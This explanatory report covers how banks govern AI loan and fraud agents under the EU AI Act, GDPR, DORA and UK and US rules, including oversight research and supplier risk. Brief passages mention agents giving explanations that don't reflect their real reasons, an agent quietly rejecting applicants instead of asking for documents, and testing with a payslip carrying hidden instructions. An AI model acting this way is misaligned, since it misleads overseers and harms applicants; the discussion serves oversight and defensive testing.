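The amending regulation took effect less than a week before the deadline it postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July and its entry into force to three days later. The high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including credit, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

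When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it wanted the rules to start once technical standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for banks to plan around, but the rules will now start in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready.

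The argument for waiting rests mainly on the standards. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without one, each bank must decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and may have to redo the work when a standard appears. The European Parliament and Council also cite the late appointment of national authorities and higher-than-expected costs. The Commission's own guidelines on classification, due on 2 February, were late too, and more than 110 EU businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argued that the Act cannot work effectively without standards, guidance and compliance tools.

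The argument for delay is weaker for banks than for most other industries. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* quotes the head of a group representing independent assessors, who warned that the system couldn't fully function until national authorities could approve the assessors. Credit systems don't need those assessors. Banks also have validation teams, supervisors and record-keeping rules, and the EBA had found nothing in the Act that contradicted them. But banks lacked an agreed measure of what counts as good enough, which is a real gap for the loan agent.

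Critics objected that the delay would harm consumers. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Armangau that people could be refused a loan because of a biased model without their knowledge or consent. The European consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation almost exclusively for the benefit of large technology companies. Discrimination in lending is already unlawful, though, and the EU's revised consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation and a human review of an automated credit assessment. But those rights help people who suspect a problem, whereas the postponed duties would make the bank look for bias before anyone complains. At 2,000 applications a day, the loan agent would decide about 970,000 in the 16 months between the old date and the new one.

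The amendment didn't postpone the right to an explanation, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A rejected applicant would have trouble using the right before then.

The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. Systems in service before 2 December 2027 fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030 regardless, but commercial banks have no such deadline. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that if one unit of a system is lawfully in service in time, later units of the same type and model benefit too. On that reading, a bank could start the limited stage of its release plan in November 2027, with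 100 small loans a day, and expand the following spring to 2,000 loans a day of up to €20,000 each. The agent could then pay out 400 times as much money each day under the same design. This gives banks a reason to put agents into service before the deadline.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the test as substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider's original compliance assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An older system never had such an assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with. A statistical score with a fixed formula could stay exempt for many years. The loan agent probably couldn't, because the vendor will eventually replace its language model. If the bank sends the agent back to the shadow stage after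 each model change, as it should, its records will show that it considered the change important, which could decide whether the exemption ends. A bank that wants to keep the exemption therefore has a reason to call such changes minor and test them less.

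## Keeping a person responsible for the decision

A loan agent that has passed every test will still get some applications wrong, and the bank has to decide who is responsible for those errors. Banks usually assign a person to oversee the agent. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require human oversight of the systems it lists as high-risk.

### In the loop and on the loop

For the loan agent, a person in the loop would be an officer who approves every decision, and a person on the loop would be someone who watches totals and alerts. An officer in the loop can notice that one applicant's income is implausible, but at 2,000 applications in an eight-hour day the agent finishes one about every 14 seconds, too fast for a watcher to check each one. The watcher would see the approval rate jump from 70% to 85% within the hour, but could easily miss twenty misread payslips, which would move the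 day's rate by at most one percentage point, about as much as it varies by chance.

The bank has less choice with the fraud agent, because a thief can empty an account while an alert waits for an analyst. The bank would normally let the agent freeze the account and have an analyst check afterwards. That works as long as the analysts keep up. If the agent wrongly froze 3,000 accounts overnight and each took ten minutes to check, clearing them would take 500 hours, or a full day's work for 67 analysts.

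### What EU law requires

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, disregarding or reversing that output, and stopping the system. The deployer must assign people with the competence, training and authority to do this. Article 14 doesn't prescribe either of the two designs, but requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. *Better together* points out that the main purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an officer who checks only whether the bank will get its money back is not doing enough.

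The Act also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. This requirement is weak because a training slide might meet it, and the Act doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. A bank can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the applicant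 give their view, contest the result and have a person step in. It is debatable whether automation is ever "necessary" for a loan that an officer could decide. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment under which automation could count as necessary even if a person could make the decision.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign each decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had decided. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Had the Court ruled otherwise, the agency would have owed the applicant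 no explanation, and the bank would have owed her one without knowing how the score was produced.

That case concerned an outside agency's score, so it doesn't settle what an officer inside the bank must do. But the EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a review is token, since a reviewer should approve most of a good agent's recommendations, but spending only half a minute on each file would be harder to defend.

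*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned a phone company that refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would suffice, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if the loan agent had recorded an applicant's monthly income as €240, the bank might have to tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan with an income of €2,400. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

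### Reasons without review in the United States

US law entitles people who are refused credit to the reasons, but gives them no general right to have a person review the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

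These duties apply whether a person or an agent decides. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse vague reasons. The CFPB has since withdrawn many of its guidance documents, but the duty remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The changes to Regulation B that the CFPB proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination and special lending programmes, not these notices.

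A US notice is less likely than a European explanation to reveal that a payslip was misread. The lender can give "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as the reason without stating the income figure it used, so the applicant may simply believe it.

### Six minutes or thirty seconds

Some oversight frameworks keep a person in charge of every loan decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) rates AI loan approval as high-risk and reserves the final decision for a loan officer or risk manager, who can also pause the system. How much this slows the loan agent depends on how long the officer spends on each file. The table assumes a reviewer works 7.5 hours a day.

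| What people review | Files a day | Time per file | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file, with the documents open | 2,000 | 6 minutes | 200 | 27 |
| Every file, at a glance | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 17 | 2 to 3 |
| Only files that software flags as doubtful | 200 | 15 minutes | 50 | 7 |
| Only refusals that applicants contest | 60 | 30 minutes | 30 | 4 |

In 30 seconds, an officer can read the agent's summary but can't check it against the payslip, so the review is a formality. The bank pays for 17 hours of this work a day, but the reviews do little to prevent errors and probably little to prevent a breach of Article 22.

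If a reviewer costs the bank €60,000 a year, a six-minute review costs about €3.60, and a full day of reviews costs less than half the amount of one €20,000 loan. The expense matters more for a €500 loan, and 27 reviewers are hard to justify if the agent was supposed to replace 30 people. For larger loans, the case against reviewing everything depends mostly on whether reviewers find the errors.

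As an invented example, suppose 1% of files, or 20 a day, are wrong. Full review that catches 40% of them stops eight. If software instead flags half of the wrong files, and reviewers with more time per file catch 80% of those, they also stop eight, with a quarter of the labour. The second design fails if the software misses the same errors as the agent. A bank has to measure how many errors each design catches to choose between them.

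### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Recent experiments are mostly discouraging, though none of those below tested loan officers who check an autonomous agent. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports, which is the closest of these tasks to reading payslips. When correcting a wrong figure took extra work, participants accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference, and people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. The participants were online workers, not trained staff, but the lesson is easy to apply to approval screens, many of which need one click to accept and a written justification to overturn. The bank could instead have the reviewer type in the applicant's income before the agent's figure appears, which takes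 the same effort whether or not the two figures match.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

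If the bank's reviewers caught the same 39%, 12 of the day's 20 wrong files would get through. Trained loan officers may do better, since a payslip is simpler than code and the advanced programmers in the study caught more than the beginners. But conditions at the bank are worse in one respect, because errors would be rarer. Two thirds of the agent's work in the experiment was faulty in some way, while each of the bank's 27 reviewers would check about 74 files a day and see fewer than one error on average. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. This comparison is based on 35 tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

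The bank could plant known errors in the review queue. If it added 40 doctored files a day, with payment on them blocked, reviewers would see mistakes often enough to keep looking for them. After a month, the bank would also know what share of the planted errors reviewers catch, which no regulator currently requires it to measure.

A better display may not make reviewers much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record that people use to check an agent's work. The 12 people who tried the new version found errors faster, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Across the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process looked "reasonable". Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest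 gain in accuracy, but a bank shouldn't assume that faster reviews are more accurate.

Reviewers can also fail by overruling the machine. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment at the European Commission's research centre in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both. The researchers warned the second group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate, but the two groups overruled the advice just as often.

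Neither group followed it much, even though most participants would have earned more if they had. They departed from it partly to suit their own preferences, and some said in interviews that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The loans were worth about €4 each, so real officers might take more care. But the result undermines the idea that an officer's signature protects applicants from discrimination, one of the risks Article 14 is meant to reduce.

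Some evidence suggests that people can check AI recommendations effectively. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine of the studies it covered reported automation bias and four didn't. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and the survey suggests that many other participants may have had no reason to check carefully. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used records from an online lender to small businesses. It found that officers added more profit, beyond the AI's recommendations, when there was more soft information, which is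 hard to reduce to figures.

Officers therefore seem most useful when they know something the agent doesn't, such as when a refused applicant explains that last month's payslip was low because of unpaid leave. This favours the review of contested refusals that Article 22 already requires. That review would miss loans that were too generous, however, because nobody contests those.

Officers may also lose the skills they need for review. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation erodes overseers' judgement, and that repeated requests for approval make people stop reading them. They recommend training, rotation and deliberate practice. The bank could, for example, have each officer decide a few applications a day from scratch.

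### Making someone answer for the whole process

According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board argued in May 2026 that firms were relying on human oversight of individual outputs, and that this was inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before generative AI.

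There is a good case for holding the process owner responsible. A reviewer can only accept or reject each file, but the owner can change the agent's instructions, lower its payment cap or refuse the vendor's next update. One such change might prevent more bad loans than 27 reviewers catch. Heads of lending have also always been responsible for thousands of loans they never saw.

Banks have made similar points. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms at its meetings in late 2025 said agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These firms have an interest in relying less on human review, since reviewers cost money. In its October guidance, the Financial Stability Board still expects people to approve some actions.

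The UK's senior managers regime is the obvious model. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual bankers to account, and it has applied to banks since 2016. Regulators approve the people who hold specified senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only if it shows that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position.

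The PRA has already used the regime to fine a manager after a technology failure. In 2018, many customers of TSB, a British bank, lost access to their accounts when it moved them to a new computer platform. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank managed its main IT supplier properly. He could be liable without having written any faulty software. But the fine came five years after the failure, so the regime protects customers mainly by making other managers act before something goes wrong.

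Which steps are reasonable for an AI agent is less clear. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP complained that recent findings on AI from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK conduct regulator, did little to clarify what it expects. Six days later, the FCA issued guidance that applies existing duties in full to agents that move money, according to Policy Authority's *AI Agent Governance*, a blog post from a compliance software company. The FCA wants firms to show that their controls work, and a written policy alone is not enough evidence.

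In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees firms that trade securities for customers, has more detailed rules on supervision. Each firm must have written procedures and assign a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, to each type of business. That person must review the firm's transactions, but the firm can choose which ones to review in detail based on risk. The chief executive must certify every year that the firm has processes to maintain and test its compliance policies. FINRA told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The rules would cover an agent that traded shares for the bank's brokerage arm, but not the loan agent. A bank could still copy the method of naming a supervisor and setting a written rule for what that person examines, whereas the UK regime lets the manager decide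 what to examine.

### Whether the manager can see enough

A bank might name its head of consumer lending as the person responsible for its AI loan agent. She has a motive to refuse a hasty release, because she could lose money and her career if the agent fails. But if her bonus depends on how much the bank lends, she may also have a motive to approve one. And since she would defend herself by showing the steps she took, she might collect reports and signatures that make her look diligent, even if she learns little from them.

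She also needs to know what the agent is doing. If it began rejecting applicants instead of asking them for a missing page, her dashboard would show only faster decisions and eventually fewer defaults. Someone could find the fault in the logs, but only by thinking to count how often the agent wrote to applicants before rejecting them. The agent's explanations may not help, since, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents can give reasons that don't reflect what drove their actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

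So the manager needs figures that don't come from the agent. Officers could decide 50 randomly chosen applications a day without seeing the agent's answer, which would occupy two people at 15 minutes per application. This would also keep the officers in practice. After 20 working days they would have 1,000 comparisons. If ten of these showed errors by the agent, the manager could estimate its error rate at between about 0.5% and 1.8%. She would also want to know how many planted errors the reviewers catch and how many contested refusals they overturn. She needs the power to return the agent to an earlier stage of release without the consent of the people whose sales targets depend on it.

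Without those means, she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The same can happen to a junior officer who approves a file every 30 seconds. A manager who can't get these figures has a good reason to refuse responsibility for the agent. If she accepts it without them, she would find it hard to argue later under the UK regime that her decision was reasonable.

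## Renting the AI model from an outside company

The head of consumer lending can lower the loan agent's payment cap or return it to an earlier stage of release. She has no such power over the agent's language model, because another company makes it and can change it or stop supplying it. The EU addresses this kind of dependence in DORA, its law on technology risk at financial firms. Under Article 28, a bank stays fully responsible for its legal obligations whatever technology it buys from outside, so it is still responsible for the loan if the rented model misreads a payslip.

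### The companies behind the loan agent

The invented bank built the agent on a platform that it licenses from a software vendor. The platform tracks each application, calls the tools and writes the log. When the agent has to read a document or choose its next step, the platform sends a request to a language model, which an AI developer makes and rents out. If each of the 20 steps in an application needs one request, the bank sends the developer 40,000 requests a day, many of them containing customers' payslips.

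| Company | What it supplies | What the bank loses if the service fails |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | The platform that runs the agent's steps, tools and logs | The agent, and perhaps the record of what it did |
| AI developer | The language model that reads documents and chooses steps | The agent's ability to read or decide anything |
| Cloud company | The computers that run the model | The model, and any other bank systems on the same cloud |

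The bank has contracts with the vendor and the developer, and the cloud company is the developer's subcontractor. Many banks instead rent a model through their cloud company, which makes the developer the subcontractor. The software works the same either way, but the choice determines which company owes the bank the contractual rights that DORA requires.

### What DORA requires of the bank

DORA's stricter duties apply to services that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Banks classify their own functions. Deciding up to €40 million of consumer loans a day should qualify, and so should freezing accounts to prevent theft. Drafting internal memos would not, even if the assistant doing it used the same language model.

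Before signing a contract, the bank must check that the developer is suitable and meets appropriate security standards, and look for conflicts of interest. The bank must consider whether the developer would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on the developer for other critical work. The bank records the contract in a register of all its technology contracts, which supervisors can ask to see. It must tell its supervisor about planned contracts for critical functions, but it does not need the supervisor's approval.

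The contract itself must describe the service, state where the supplier will process data, and explain how the bank gets its data back if the supplier fails. For a critical function, it must also include:

- precise performance targets;
- notice of anything that could materially affect the service;
- rights for the bank and its supervisors to inspect and audit the supplier;
- a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the bank moves elsewhere.

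Every contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract critical work, and on what conditions. For the loan agent, the bank must consider whether it and its supervisor could still follow what happens after the developer passes data to the cloud company.

Once the agent is running, independent testers must test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical function. The largest banks must also let testers imitate real attackers on live systems at least every three years, and suppliers have to cooperate. Banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly must use outside testers for these simulated attacks. To test the loan agent, the testers could submit a payslip with hidden instructions and see whether any money leaves the bank. Such tests check for break-ins and breakdowns, so they would be unlikely to reveal whether the agent turns down too many seasonal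 workers.

The bank must report major incidents to its national authority, which passes the reports on to the ECB if the ECB supervises the bank directly. DORA leaves the deadlines to a separate EU standard. If the developer's service fails at 9:00 on a Monday and the bank classifies the outage as major at 11:00, the first notification is due by 15:00, four hours after classification. A fuller report must follow within 72 hours of that notification, and a final one within a month of that report. A bank that is slow to classify an incident should normally still notify within 24 hours of noticing it. If the incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must also tell them without undue delay.

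An outage clearly counts as an incident under DORA. A week of misread payslips may not, because the definition refers to events that compromise the security of a firm's systems, and the agent could make hundreds of bad loans while every system works as designed.

### Where an AI contract resists these rules

DORA's clauses fit language models poorly, and the audit right is an example. An auditor can visit the developer's offices, read its security policies and check who has access to customers' data. But the bank mostly wants to know why the model made a particular mistake, such as reading €24,000 on a payslip that showed €2,400 for the month. The answer lies in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and in the data used to train it. Developers of rented models usually keep both secret, and even with a copy of the weights, the bank's staff couldn't work out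 the reason from them. DORA also lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights, so a bank may get a certificate about the developer's security instead.

Performance targets have a similar weakness, because technology contracts usually promise availability rather than accuracy. A service can meet a target of 99.9% availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and still misread one payslip in 50. DORA calls for quantitative and qualitative targets but does not specify what they must measure. The bank could ask the developer to guarantee a level of accuracy on the bank's own test documents. A developer with thousands of customers has little reason to agree, because its model is a general product and its accuracy depends partly on the bank's instructions.

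The developer also decides when the model changes. DORA requires a bank to record, test, approve and verify every change to its systems, which it can't do if the developer replaces the model without warning. Developers commonly offer dated versions that don't change before they are retired, and the bank should rent one of those. The contract should name the version as part of the service. Otherwise the developer only has to tell the bank about developments that could affect the agreed service levels. If those levels cover only availability, the developer might not have to report a new model that reads payslips differently.

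These rules bind the bank but not the developer, which can legally refuse the clauses. If it does, the bank can't use the model for a critical function without breaching DORA. The lawyer who reviews the contract may therefore have more power to keep the loan agent out of use than the people who test the agent. The rules also favour large suppliers, because a small developer may not be able to afford repeated audits or a simulated attack, while a large one can spread the cost over many banks.

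### Leaving a developer at short notice

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A bank that depended on one of them would have been without it for 19 days.

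If the loan agent had used one of these models, DORA's transition period would not have helped, because a contract can't oblige a company to provide a service that its government has prohibited. Over the 19 days of the withdrawal, 38,000 people would have applied for loans. If the bank still had 30 loan officers, each taking 15 minutes per application, they could have decided 900 applications a day, or 11,700 over the 13 working days in that period. The other 26,300 people would still have been waiting.

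The bank could keep much of the agent if it changed models. The credit score, the payment software with its €20,000 cap, and the test set don't depend on the developer. The test set is the bank's most valuable asset if it leaves the developer, because the bank can use it to find out within days what a new model gets wrong.

The instructions are harder to move to a new model. The bank wrote them by trial and error for the old one, and another may respond differently to the same sentence. For example, if the instructions say to write to the applicant whenever two documents conflict, the old model might have ignored a €3 rounding difference, while the new one might write to hundreds of people about such differences. The bank would also have to reset the rules for passing doubtful files to staff, since it based them on the old model's typical mistakes. It would then have to repeat its tests and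 release the agent in stages again.

The following table gives invented but plausible times for this work at a bank that starts from nothing and at one that keeps a second developer's model on standby.

| Work | Starting from nothing | With a model on standby |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a contract with another developer | 13 weeks | Already signed |
| Rewrite the instructions and reconnect the tools | 2 weeks | Done whenever the agent changes |
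| Check 3,000 test applications, with ten staff | 7 working days | Done for the current version |
| Run the shadow stage | 1 week | Runs all year on a sample |
| Run the limited stage | 6 weeks | Runs all year on 100 small loans a day |

The first bank would need more than five months to get a replacement ready, and the withdrawn model would have returned long before then. The second bank could switch within days, but it might start with a lower cap because its standby model had only handled small loans. To be able to switch this quickly, it pays for a second contract, a second set of instructions and regular checks on the standby model, even if the model is never needed.

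A standby model from another American developer could be subject to the same export controls, and one from a European developer might run on the same cloud. A bank can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, since nobody can recall the copy. But the bank then has to maintain the model and may have no developer to call when it fails. Quality may also suffer, since the open-weight Kimi K3 was much less consistent than the best rented model in tests by Li and colleagues. The cheapest protection may be to use a less advanced model in the first place, if it reads payslips well enough. The June order covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models, so banks using its older ones were presumably unaffected.

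A loan agent's outage makes customers wait longer for a decision, but the bank can't go even a few days without its fraud agent, because thieves would keep emptying accounts. The bank should keep its older machine-learning score and fixed rules ready to hold suspicious payments without the language model. They would be cruder and would probably stop more honest payments, but they could take over within minutes.

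DORA requires an exit plan for every critical function. The bank must document the plan, test it sufficiently, and identify other suppliers or a way to bring the work in-house. It must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming the service to customers. DORA also requires the EU authorities to set standards for continuity tests that take account of a supplier's insolvency and, where relevant, political risks in its home country. The June withdrawal is that kind of risk. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports the view of Copla, a compliance vendor, that most firms think a termination clause and a notice period are enough. Copla has an interest in finding firms unprepared, but it rightly distinguishes between being allowed to leave and being able to leave. A good examiner would ask when the bank last ran real applications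 on the standby model and how many the model got wrong.

### How the EU oversees critical suppliers

One bank's exit plan does little to reduce the risk from a supplier that hundreds of banks depend on. DORA therefore lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate some technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

The authorities start from the banks' registers of contracts. As ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes, they then assess how much harm a supplier's failure would do, whether financial firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. Suppliers can object before the decision is final. (ESMA is the European Securities and Markets Authority, one of the three.)

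The first list came out on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies:

- **Cloud and software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP
- **Data centres and telecoms:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion and Orange
- **IT services and consulting:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services
- **Financial data and technology:** Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services and LSEG Data and Risk

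Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all develop AI models, but none is on the list primarily as an AI developer. Companies that mainly make AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral, are not on it. The authorities must update the list every year, but they do not appear to have published a new one by early December 2026.

Model developers may be absent from the first list because banks probably still made little use of language models for critical work when they filed the registers behind it. Oddly, the EU's overseer can examine the service, including its subcontractors, if a bank rents a model from a designated cloud company, but has no direct power over the developer if the bank rents the same model directly from it. A developer can ask to be designated, but it would then have to pay for its own oversight. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, objected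 to the list more broadly, pointing to disruptive incidents at suppliers that weren't on it.

One of the three authorities serves as lead overseer for each designated company. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes to security, contract terms or subcontracting. If the company withholds information or refuses an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months.

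These fines don't apply if a company rejects a recommendation. It has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it won't, and the overseer can name it publicly if the explanation is inadequate. After that, bank supervisors can order banks to suspend the service or end the contract as a last resort. This power is hard to use against a cloud company that runs half of a bank's systems, because the order could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. The law therefore requires supervisors to weigh that risk and give banks time to move.

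The oversight is also new and thinly staffed. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, its first year is 2026 and it has about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each company on the list.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK has a similar regime with a shorter list. Its rules came into force on 1 January 2025 and let the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA directly oversee companies that the Treasury designates, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* reports that the first four are Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, with effect from 13 July 2026. Earlier in the year, a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers,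 but the Treasury has so far named only cloud and technology companies.

British regulators can by statute direct a designated company to act, and can restrict or prohibit its services to financial firms. EU overseers can only recommend changes, such as to how a cloud company installs updates.

In the United States, the main text is guidance on third-party relationships that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued in June 2023. It covers supplier relationships from planning and due diligence through contract negotiation and monitoring to termination. Banks are expected to be more rigorous where the supplier supports critical activities. The guidance covers much the same topics as DORA but is not legally binding. A US bank can therefore sign a contract without audit rights if it decides that the risk is acceptable, but a euro-area bank can't do so for a critical function. The new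 guidance that the agencies proposed in September would not be binding either.

The Bank Service Company Act lets US agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks as if the banks did the work themselves. It is uncertain whether renting out a general-purpose language model is such a service. US regulators had set no formal expectations on AI-enabled cyberattacks by late May 2026, according to Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*.

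| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text on suppliers | Binding law (DORA) | Binding rules for designated companies | Non-binding guidance of 2023 |
| Designated companies | 19 | 4 | No comparable list |
| Strongest power over a supplier | Fines for refusing to cooperate | Directions and bans on services | Examination of some suppliers |

### How well banks cope

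On 7 July 2026, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the heads of the banks that the ECB supervises directly. She explained in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) that new AI models can find weaknesses in software and write working attacks much faster than before. She asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. Among other things, the plan had to cover faster security fixes, better detection of attacks and a check that the bank still managed its suppliers adequately. She also reminded banks that they are "fully accountable" for risks from outsourced services.

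The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, published a warning on the same day. In its press release, the ESRB called for a coordinated response that included AI providers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Neither text gives supervisors new power over AI developers.

The letter is mostly about criminals who use AI against banks, but it also creates a problem for banks that use agents. Buch wants them to install security fixes quickly and to write this into their contracts with suppliers. A careful bank, however, keeps its language model at one version and tests any replacement for weeks. It can still install fixes to the surrounding software quickly. If the fix is to the model itself, the bank should install it and return the agent to a lower payment cap while it repeats the tests, because leaving a known weakness open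 for weeks would be worse than lending less.

Buch also postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on the plans. The questionnaire slowed banks but revealed few faults in the short run, and work on the plans might reveal more.

Lack of access to AI models has become a separate supplier risk for banks. In July, TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) reported that euro-area banks did not have access to certain restricted versions of powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Because of decisions that neither they nor their supervisors control, these banks could face attackers with strong tools while lacking some of the best tools for defence.

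The ECB was still assessing the plans in November. Its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the banks the ECB supervises use AI, and 85% use generative AI. It also notes that outsourcing key activities to digital providers makes banks more efficient but more dependent on them.

The ECB's latest annual review of each bank found cyber and technology weaknesses at 92% of lenders, and nearly three quarters received poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The scores are more worrying than the 92%, because supervisors weigh how serious the faults are before giving them. A thorough examiner will find some fault at almost any large bank. Both figures cover technology risk as a whole, so they don't show how many banks would fail to replace an AI developer.

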